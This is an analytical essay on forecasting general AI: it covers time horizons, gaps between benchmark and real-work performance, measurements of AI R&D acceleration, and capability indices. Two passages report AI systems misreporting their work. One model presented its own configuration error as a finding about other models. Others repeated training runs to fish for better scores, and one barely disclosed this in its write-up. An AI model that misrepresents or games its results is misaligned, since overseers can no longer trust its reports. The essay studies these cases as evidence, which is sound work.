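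This is close to Naam's figure, but it comes from extending the line far below the shortest task in either band. The 50% horizon is more reliable because, at 2.2 hours, it falls inside the shorter band. METR's 40 hours is 18 times as long, so the gap is large at either success level.

### What could explain the gap

One of three objections Naam records to his comparison is that the ECI may be the wrong index to use. But METR has tested GPT-6 Astra directly, without relying on an index, and found a 50% horizon of about a working week, or 40 hours. If the ratio between the model's 50% and 80% horizons is the same as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon is about 7 hours, slightly longer than the benchmark horizon Naam's ratios imply for OpenAI's models.

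Replacing the overall index with one for software alone doesn't help much either. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall and 164 on software benchmarks. If that two-point difference accounted for a factor of 33 in time horizon, then Claude Fable 5.1, with 167 on software, would have a horizon about 190 times as long as Astra's on software tasks, and no measurement suggests a gap anywhere near that large.

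Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies that published data. This could help explain why the ratio rises from 33 to 133 when Naam uses the most capable AI from any company. It would not explain the ratio of 33, which compares OpenAI's results with benchmark scores for matching models. Anthropic's models might still do more useful work than other companies' models with the same benchmark scores. To close the gap between benchmark scores and real work, they would have to complete without help about 80% of tasks lasting six or seven hours.

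Most of the evidence comparing benchmark trends with results on real work is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

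The objection about impossible tasks is much stronger. METR can check that its tasks have solutions, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault in someone else's system or to implement an idea that can't work. If a fifth of tasks are impossible, an agent that completes 46% of all tasks has completed 57.5% of the possible ones. The table repeats the earlier calculation for different shares of impossible tasks, assuming the same share in both bands. The last column compares the result with a benchmark horizon of 6.6 hours.

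| Impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Gap at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes | 24 times |
| 10% | 3.0 hours | 26 minutes | 15 times |
| 20% | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes | 9 times |
| 30% | 5.7 hours | 78 minutes | 5 times |

The true share of impossible tasks is unknown. For monitoring training runs it can't be above 21%, because agents succeeded at the other 79%, but it could be higher for other kinds of tasks. Impossible tasks are also part of real work, and a good employee would notice one and say so. A fair comparison would require knowing how often OpenAI's researchers succeed at the same tasks.

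Familiarity with the code may matter even more. METR timed newcomers to each task, and its own engineers were 5 to 18 times as fast on software they maintained. If OpenAI's estimates describe a researcher who already knows the code, a three-hour task at OpenAI could correspond to a task of 15 to 54 hours on METR's scale. That difference alone would shrink a 33-fold gap to between about 2-fold and 7-fold, but it would explain none of the gap if OpenAI's estimates describe a newcomer.

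OpenAI's requirement that agents finish without help also lowers their score. In the six months before its September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, the 35% success rate without help would imply a rate above 70% with help, not far below the benchmark's 84%. This estimate is rough because OpenAI changed its method in between. An intervention could also be anything from answering a reasonable question to rescuing a failed attempt, and only a rescue clearly shows that the agent lacked ability.

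Naam is therefore right that a forecaster can't assume companies can hand AI tasks as long as the benchmark horizon. But these differences could account for most of the 33-fold ratio, so the ratio is a poor estimate of how much less capable AI is at real work than on benchmarks.

### Epoch's office and the freelance market

Epoch AI tried a more direct test that used human standards instead of time estimates. Its *How close is AI to taking my job* had proposed choosing tasks that people regularly do at work and repeatedly checking how well AI does them. In a first attempt, AI failed every task from one senior researcher's job. Epoch later expanded the test to include other work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results against what it expects of its employees.

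In the October 2026 round, Hong and colleagues found that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if a human had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing to finish their answers, so 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models.

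Hong and colleagues point out that a score of 65% does not mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, since the models may have met the easier requirements first. Progress could also look slow and then become sudden. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model has a 90% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its average score is 90%, but it meets all ten only 35% of the time. Raising each chance to 98% adds eight points to the average score but increases the share of fully acceptable work from 35% to 82%.

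Epoch removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work. Removing the task makes the test more useful for comparing models, but it also means that a result of "no task passed" excludes a task that Fable 5.1 could usually do.

All six models failed Hong's November round. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly tied at the top of the ECI. This gives some support to the objection that Anthropic's models do more real work for a given benchmark score, but the evidence comes from only one office. The choice of human standard still matters, because two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

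AI agents' success rates on freelance work are also low but rising fast. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work and count the project as automated if the agent's work is at least as good. The best agent automated 2.5% of projects when the benchmark was released. Claude Fable 5 later automated 15.8%, about twice as many as Claude Opus 4.8. The newer models also had better supporting software, so the improvement isn't due to the models alone.

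A forecast based on the software benchmark would have badly overestimated how many of these projects AI could do, but it would have correctly predicted rapid improvement. The index can't show whether AI's progress on real work is keeping pace with the benchmark, because converting a share of projects into a time horizon requires knowing how the success rate falls as projects get longer.

### METR's trials of software developers

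Even where AI can't finish a task alone, it may save a person time. METR tested this in early 2025 with a randomised trial of experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) reports that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, though they believed it was making them faster. The best models at the time had a horizon of about an hour, so a reader of the benchmark would have expected AI to help.

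METR also gave a small set of the developers' tasks to an AI agent working alone. The agent's code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed a manual review. A benchmark that relied on those tests would have counted many pieces of work as successes that a reviewer would have sent back. This part of the gap between benchmarks and studies of real work comes from how the work is scored, and would exist even if both used the same estimate of how long each task takes a person.

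The slowdown finding is now out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that newer data suggest a material speed-up from more recent models, but that the original method has become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld some tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work and the trial might have barred them from using it.

Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them but doesn't help with the rest. AI saves 25% of the time overall. If the developer withholds three of the tasks that AI speeds up from the trial, the measured saving falls to 14%. For this reason, METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the one in its raw data. Many developers also now run several agents at once, so the time taken by each task no longer shows how much they get done.

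The two trials show that AI went from hindering experienced developers to helping them within about a year. They don't reliably measure the size of the new effect, so we can't tell from them whether usefulness grew as fast as the time horizon.

### A later date or a broken trend

Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. OpenAI's March and October success rates allow a test of this claim over a longer period and at other success levels.

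| Success level | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.5 hours | 11.7 hours | 3.2 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5.0 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The same data support opposite conclusions depending on the success rate chosen. At 80% success, the time horizon on real work is growing far more slowly than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, as Naam says, but at 25% it is growing slightly faster. The results differ because agents improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattened the line relating success rate to task length. Extending that flatter line down to tasks of a few minutes gives a low 80% horizon that barely grows.

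If the slope is instead fixed at METR's typical 0.6 in both months, the rise in success rates corresponds to a horizon that doubled every 3.6 months. Impossible tasks could also make growth look slow, because they cap the success rate and agents approach that cap first on short tasks. If 20% of tasks were impossible in both months, the estimated doubling time at 80% success falls from 19 months to 6.

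At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a constant ratio would delay the forecast date by a manageable amount, 18 months for a ratio of 33 and 8 months for a ratio of 5.

If the gap grows, the delay could be far longer. Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026, the 80% horizon on OpenAI's tasks would reach a working month in mid-2029 if it doubled every 3.6 months, but not until about 2041 if it doubled every 19 months. The 50% horizon would reach a working month in about August 2028 at METR's pace and May 2029 at the pace in the table. Naam's argument therefore matters much more to a forecaster who needs high reliability than to one who can check the output and discard the failures.

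Past forecasts don't settle the matter either. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that his March 2025 estimates of where existing trends would lead by the end of 2026 had been too low. Naam criticises one of Todd's newer extrapolations as too high. Both could be right, since extrapolating a trend can underestimate future benchmark results while overestimating how well the same models perform on real work.

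The data so far clearly show that agents do worse on real work than on the benchmark, but not that the gap is growing. They can't rule that out either, because they cover only two months at one company, and the mix of tasks changed during that time. The most useful further evidence would be agents' success rate on real tasks of 10 to 20 minutes, excluding impossible ones. The benchmark results imply a rate of about 99%, while a rate near 80% would support Naam's account of slow progress in reliability.

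## When the single task is AI research

If AI matched humans at AI research, it would do the research that produces better AI. Parity on this task could therefore help bring about general AI, as well as being evidence that it is near. This makes AI research the best case for relying on a single task.

### The argument since 1965

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". But his machine was general from the start, so his argument doesn't show that a narrow skill could start the process.

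The modern version begins with less. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* asks what would follow if AI could do AI research without people. Its answer is that companies could soon run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, and that better software alone might then drive rapid progress, without waiting for factories to make more chips. To get from there to general AI, five things have to be true:

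1. AI can do the work of AI researchers.
2. Companies can run it in large enough numbers, or fast enough, to multiply the research they do.
3. The extra labour speeds up progress, even though experiments need scarce computing power.
4. Better AI speeds up research by more than the remaining discoveries get harder.
5. The improvements extend to most other cognitive work.

People who expect the process to start soon usually believe that much of AI research is software engineering. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* lists this among its premises, along with the view that models are reaching high levels of human competence. If the premise about software engineering is wrong, parity on coding does not establish even the first of the five.

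The third and fourth have to be judged together. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability also doubles the speed of research, but the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work. Each doubling then takes 75% as long as the one before, so if the first takes a year, all the rest fit into the following three years. If each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, progress slows down, with the doublings taking 1 year, 1.5 years, 2.25 years and so on. Progress also slows if the work grows by 1.5 times but a shortage of computing power means that doubling AI's ability speeds up research only 1.41 times, though in that case each doubling takes only about 6% longer than the last.

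AI can speed up research before it matches human researchers. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that, for now, combining people and AI is a better way to speed up research than replacing the people. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026), AI agents already write code and run experiments, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

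### How the AI Futures model gets its dates

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, has turned this argument into a model with 33 parameters. Three of its milestones matter here:

- An automated coder is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would sooner dismiss its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.
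- A top-expert-dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is more than general AI requires.

The model tracks effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the gains from better methods. In the original version, the forecaster chose a METR time horizon at which an AI would count as an automated coder. The model then estimated how much effective compute it would take to reach that horizon, based on the relation between the two.

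One parameter sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the horizon is than the last. At 1, every doubling takes the same amount of progress, and below 1, each takes less than the one before. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing this parameter alone can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

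The earlier date for a horizon of a 40-year career, early 2030, assumes 11 doublings of 3.6 months each. In a simplified calculation, if each doubling takes 10% less calendar time than the one before, the horizon reaches that length around the end of 2028. If each takes 10% more, it does so in mid-2032. These two dates are more than three years apart, but the difference in pace would hardly show in the next two doublings.

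Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that horizons have "huge weaknesses" as a basis for the date. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. In August 2026 they therefore added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, meaning how many times faster programmers work with AI. They prefer uplift. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate the part above 1:

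waiting time = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. The part of the uplift above 1 would then have to grow 19-fold, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so it would reach the target in May 2028. The present uplift is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff put it at 4 on average in an April survey, which would move the date to September 2027. At 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, the date would be spring 2030. These dates still span a much narrower range than the two decades produced by the horizon parameter.

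Each forecaster then weighted the three methods and added personal judgement. The table gives their August forecasts for the automated coder, assuming companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
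| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three methods gave similar dates, but the forecasters' medians are more than two years apart, and Lifland's range spans over 40 years. The medians also change quickly. Kokotajlo's had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first estimated that real progress was at about 65% of the pace predicted in the group's earlier scenario, then revised the estimate to about 75% as more data came in.

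### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's 11-week review of Anthropic from August to October 2026. METR examined internal data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Its main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the 1.9-fold estimate.

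The estimate varies with the method, from 1.1 to 2.9 across other reasonable analyses. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. That lower figure matters for forecasting AI in general, because a company that started slowly can speed up by catching up with its rivals without moving the frontier any faster. METR said that Anthropic's slow early progress might have inflated the result, as might models fitted too closely to the benchmarks.

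Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier pace, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but had no decisive evidence for this. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

Larger models are another possible explanation for the acceleration. When benchmark progress sped up earlier in the year, Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought a one-off jump in model size was a more plausible cause than a feedback loop, since Claude Mythos cost about five times as much to use. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration it found. It also reported no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is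 Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Most of the key evidence is secret, so outsiders can't check the two findings that matter most to the argument, AI's share of the acceleration and the absence of a bottleneck.

### From twice the progress to a forecast of 2027

Doubling overall progress would take far more than doubling the researchers' speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. Part of the progress comes from larger training runs, which AI researchers don't speed up, so better methods have to arrive about 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, which gives:

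rate of discovery ∝ √labour × √experiment compute

With the same compute, developing methods 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times. That is close to the 12 from informal polls of Anthropic's staff, but METR gave those polls little weight because respondents had spent little time thinking about them.

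The tenfold figure depends heavily on the two square roots. Under the formula, making methods arrive 2.5 times as fast requires about 6 times as much labour. Raising labour to the power 0.7 instead of 0.5 lowers the requirement to under 4 times, and a power of 0.3 raises it to about 21 times.

Five days after METR published, the AI Futures team changed its forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI (80% of the extra 0.9 is roughly 0.7). They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, gave the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

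They got July or September 2027 by extending the recent growth in research skill, late 2027 by extending the share of research work that Anthropic has automated, and mid-2028 from reports of how much AI speeds up staff. These estimates don't account for AI speeding up research further, which would make the dates earlier. They also rely heavily on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's accounts of itself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

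The earliest date, February 2027, came from the full model. Before METR's report, even the most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November 2026. The team kept only the simulated histories that matched the new figure and took the median. This is the right way to update a model one trusts, but a result with such a low predicted probability is also a reason to distrust the model. The team could not reach a firm conclusion about what had gone wrong. It also warns that it published quickly and may have made errors, though it doubts these would change the main conclusion.

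The forecast is also sensitive to the low end of METR's range. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast and 80% of the acceleration comes from AI, AI's contribution is a factor of about 1.24. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the forecasters surprised by METR's report, had expected 1.15 to 1.3 this year. A reader who finds 1.3 as believable as 2 should therefore change their forecast much less than the AI Futures team did.

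### Can models do research themselves?

For Epoch AI, Owen tested whether models could carry out a whole project alone. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and had to invent a technique for the later stages of training that would beat a strong existing one. Owen compared their results with a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen it. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training, and at equal training time it achieved 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

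Both models had repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described this in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and barely mentioned it in the write-up. A company using such results would have to check them all, which would use up some of the time saved. Newer models whose training data probably included the human method did better but still fell short, so carrying out an idea was part of the difficulty, as well as having one.

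Epoch compared the models with a published success, and many human projects with the same budget would have produced nothing worth publishing, so the 15% does not mean that Sol is 15% as good as a typical researcher. The test also covers only one invention.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) isolates a different part of the work, designing experiments and interpreting their results. It gave models eight open-ended research problems, and the same coding agent carried out the experiments for every model, so programming skill made no difference. At least two experts attempted each problem, 24 in all, and the best attempt set the human level. Claude Opus 5.5 could reach that level with less than half the computing time, a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost per run.

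Since December 2025 the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before, while their final scores still double about every 14.6 months. This can happen if progress on a problem flattens out. For example, if an expert scores 80 after 20 hours of computing and 82 after 40, a model that reaches 82 in 20 hours has a multiplier of 2, although its score is only two points higher. The multiplier is the more useful measure when computing power is scarce, but where progress is nearly flat, a small error in the score causes a large error in the multiplier.

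Sherburn's models did not have to choose the problem, and AI seems to be weaker at that:

- Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had models pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, and people agreed with each other 77% of the time. With only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing.
- Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, compared over 90,000 AI-written proposals with what researchers went on to publish. The models matched the broad directions but not the concrete approaches. A model with better ideas than the researchers would also have scored badly on this test.
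- Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar split in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

### Computing power, diminishing returns and other kinds of work

Even excellent automated researchers would have to wait for experiments. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five researchers at leading AI companies considered what would happen if 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced each employee. They expected computing power for experiments to be a bottleneck. By Cotra's formula, that 900-fold increase in labour would make discovery only 30 times as fast if compute stayed the same. And if a tenth of a project's time goes on experiments that nobody can shorten, no amount of labour can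 make the project more than ten times as fast.

AI can loosen this limit by choosing experiments better, a skill TasteVal measures, and by making training more efficient. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an agent that tried about 700 changes to a small model's training code in two days. It found about 20 that together cut training time by roughly 11%. But results on small models don't always hold for large ones, and checking whether they do requires the large training runs that are in short supply.

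The same source shows how hard it is to judge diminishing returns. In a public competition, people cut the time to train a copy of GPT-2 from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.4 minutes, over 77 records. Large improvements were still available after the first easy ones, though the contestants credited AI with helping on only four recent records. Cotra's point about easy discoveries also implies something forecasters can check. Since Anthropic can hire people only so fast, AI's help has to keep growing just to hold progress at twice the old pace, and progress would slow again if that help levelled off.

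A superhuman AI researcher might still be poor at managing people or teaching a class. Developers can test a new training method in hours, but they may need months to learn whether a manager's decisions were good, and faster research doesn't shorten that wait. An AI researcher might find ways to learn such skills from much less experience. The argument depends on this, but none of the tests above measure it. Automating physical work also requires factories to build robots. General AI, which requires only cognitive skills, could therefore arrive well before AI that transforms the whole economy.

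### Coding is only part of the job

AI research consists of different tasks, and AI's progress across them is uneven. Researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and the newer tests largely support this expectation. Even within engineering, OpenAI's agents succeed far more often at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that serves models to users.

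Suppose coding takes up half of a researcher's time and AI makes it 20 times as fast, the speedup Kokotajlo takes to indicate an automated coder. Work that used to take 100 days now takes 52.5, so the researcher is 1.9 times as fast. Even instant coding could not make this researcher more than twice as fast. By Cotra's formula, the 1.9-fold speedup would make discovery about 1.4 times as fast.

Cotra's tenfold speed-up requires everything that AI doesn't help with to fit into a tenth of the original time. That is hard to reconcile with the models' weakness at choosing questions, or with METR's finding that AI had not yet carried out major model-training tasks on its own. Either choosing questions takes little of a researcher's time, or researchers have moved to projects that consist mostly of coding, or the tenfold figure is too high.

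METR's simpler timelines model treats coding and research judgement as one skill, which is convenient but assumes away this difficulty. Forecasters can extrapolate the trend in coding ability to estimate when an automated coder will arrive. For an automated researcher, they also need to know how fast models are improving at designing experiments and choosing problems. There is now about a year of rapid progress in experiment design to extrapolate from, but the tests of choosing problems are too new to show a trend.

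## Combining many measures into one forecast

A forecast based on one task goes wrong if that task is unusual, and using many tasks reduces this risk. The simplest way is to use a capability index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each AI model a single score. A forecaster can add profiles of separate abilities, surveys, forecasting sites and models of what drives progress. Each offsets some weakness in the others, but they share more data than they appear to.

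### One score from many benchmarks

The ECI combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It applies item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of test items and the ability of test takers together. Educational testers developed the method to compare students who had taken different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

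A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. The table applies the formula to two made-up models, A with an ability of 150 and B with 160. The figures for WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, come from Epoch, and the third benchmark is made up.

| Benchmark | Difficulty | Slope | Model A (150) | Model B (160) |
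|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 145.4 | 0.08 | 59% | 76% |
| ARC-AGI | 145.4 | 0.21 | 72% | 96% |
| A harder test | 165 | 0.15 | 10% | 32% |

Epoch observes only the scores and has to estimate the abilities, difficulties and slopes from them. Once it has estimated the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes, it can work out B's ability from its 32% on the harder test alone. The log-odds of 32% are −0.75, and dividing by the slope of 0.15 gives −5, which puts B's ability at 160, 5 points below the test's difficulty. B's 76% on WeirdML gives the same answer. Epoch could therefore compare B with A even if B skipped ARC-AGI. Real scores don't agree this neatly, so Epoch gives a range for each model and leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%.

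The index combines easy and hard tests, so it can track progress for much longer than a single benchmark can. One version of GPT-5 mini, which Epoch AI puts at 142 on the index, scored 78% on practice problems for a mathematics contest and 19% on FrontierMath. A forecaster who saw only the contest score would think the model had little room left to improve, while one who saw only the FrontierMath score would think it had hardly started.

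### The trend and its acceleration

The scale is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026, with a 90% interval from 159 to 166. In November, The Epoch Brief reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. A rise of 14 points a year from the June score would have given about 168 by then, so the new model was roughly five months ahead of the trend, though an error of a few points in either score could account for much of that lead.

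The paper behind the index tested whether it predicts anything beyond its own benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, compared their ability scores with METR's time horizons and found a close match to the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.85). Single benchmarks had a median R² of 0.62. The fitted formula, with the horizon in minutes, was:

time horizon = e^(3.69 × ability − 4.58)

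On their scale, GPT-5 scored 2.65, and the best models were gaining 0.55 a year. Extending that line to November 2026 gives a horizon of about 41 hours, very close to the 40 hours METR then reported. The year-old formula predicted this well, but partly by luck, since METR had changed its tasks in between and the formula had put GPT-5's horizon at 3 hours instead of 2 hours 17 minutes.

Ho and colleagues also looked for changes in the rate of progress, and their method detected an acceleration in spring 2024, when the yearly gain went from 0.35 to 0.69. When they ran the method on simulated data in which progress never sped up, it falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average. Even if the method caught every real acceleration, it would be only about 2.6 times as likely to detect one when progress had sped up as when it hadn't.

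The data since then make the case for acceleration much stronger, because the difference between 6 and 14 points a year is hard to attribute to noise. The kind of acceleration is less clear. In the comparison of four measures described earlier, Epoch AI found that two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted later index scores best, but several steepening curves also did well. The straight lines imply that the pace changed once, while the curves imply that it will keep rising.

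### How far one number describes a model

The formula assumes that a single number can describe what a model can do. Epoch AI checked how similarly its benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, also found positive correlations between all 28 pairs of eight benchmarks.

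As on Zhu's leaderboard, some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones, which almost any test would rank the same way. Agreement in the rankings of models released in the same few months would be better evidence, but there are fewer of them to compare.

Once the common factor is removed, a small pattern of borderline significance remains. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes it as being good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and mathematics, a combination typical of Claude models. Other researchers have found one factor or three, and the *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement to the changing set of models and to benchmarks that cover too few kinds of cognitive task. The narrow coverage matters most to a forecaster, because a factor found in tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning may not predict performance in work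 such as management.

The choice of benchmarks also affects how much each one counts. Ho and colleagues use each benchmark's average score instead of its individual questions, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence. They acknowledge that their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a model that excels in one specialised field may get a low index score.

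But the index's main limit for dating general AI is that no score on it represents general AI. The scale is anchored to two models and has no maximum. At 14 points a year from 174, the best model would reach 200 in autumn 2028, but a score of 200 marks no particular milestone. Forecasters can use the index to show that progress is fast and to estimate roughly when models will master a given benchmark, but they need a target from another source to estimate a date for general AI.

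### Converting difficulty into human time

One possible target for the forecast is a length of human work. *BRIDGE*, which estimates human time from AI results, applies item response theory to individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. It matches the estimated difficulties to the times people took on METR's original 170 tasks. Difficulty rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81), and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to a task that took people 2.26 times as long.

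The researchers tested this on cybersecurity contests for which they had people's recorded times. The estimates were within a factor of two for 92% of the tasks, far better than a language model's guesses. However, the researchers had left out every task that no model could solve, because the method can't reliably place those tasks, which are the ones that forecasts of general AI depend on.

Other results suggest treating the hour estimates with caution. *BRIDGE* ranked Claude Opus 4.5 first among the models it compared and put the longest time horizon at about two hours, while METR's estimate for that model was nearly five hours. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, so a small error in estimating difficulty could make a 3-minute task look like a 25-minute one.

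*BRIDGE* found that horizons doubled about every six months and describes this as independent support for METR's trend. The support is only partly independent, because *BRIDGE* added several benchmarks of its own but used METR's timings for the conversion into hours. Any error in those timings therefore carries over.

### Averages, minimums and the weakest ability

A profile reports each ability separately, so a forecaster can see what is missing. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines general AI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses ten abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, including general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning and memory, each worth up to 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with a severe weakness in long-term memory.

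The total can rise for years while one ability stays where it is, so extending that line may give a misleading date for general AI. Between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, the total rose by about 12 points a year. At that rate it would reach 100% in early 2029. But if nine abilities reached 100% and long-term memory stayed at zero, the total would be 90%, and the system would still start every morning with no memory of its earlier work.

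Judging systems by their lowest score instead of their average can change which one seems closer to general AI. Suppose one system scores 95% on nine abilities and 5% on the tenth, while another scores 80% on all ten. The first has the higher average, 86% against 80%, but the second has the higher minimum, 80% against 5%.

The minimum score is closer to the right test for general AI, because most jobs use several abilities and a serious gap in one can spoil the work. But it is too strict, partly because tools can fill some gaps. A model with a poor memory can keep notes, for example. Measurement error is also likely to have pushed down the lowest of ten scores. If all ten true scores were 80 and each measurement had a typical error of 5 points, the lowest measured score would average about 72. A sensible compromise is to name the essential abilities in advance, set a pass mark for each, and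 extrapolate the trend for the slowest one separately.

Even a full score would not meet the definition of general AI given at the start, because a well-educated adult can't do the work of an actuary or a patent lawyer without years of training. The profile is more useful for explaining why a forecast is too early than for predicting when general AI will arrive.

### What experts and forecasting sites say

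Surveys ask people about general AI directly, so they can cover work that no benchmark tests. The most recent large survey of AI researchers included in the April 2026 review by Sarma and colleagues dates from 2023. Its median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Those answers are hard to reconcile, because jobs consist of tasks, and machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. The more convincing of the review's two explanations is that the wording of a question strongly affects the answer. People asked about jobs may think of the hardest ones to automate, while "every task" sounds more abstract. The other explanation, that full automation also requires companies to deploy the machines, is weaker because the survey told respondents to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether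 anyone would adopt it.

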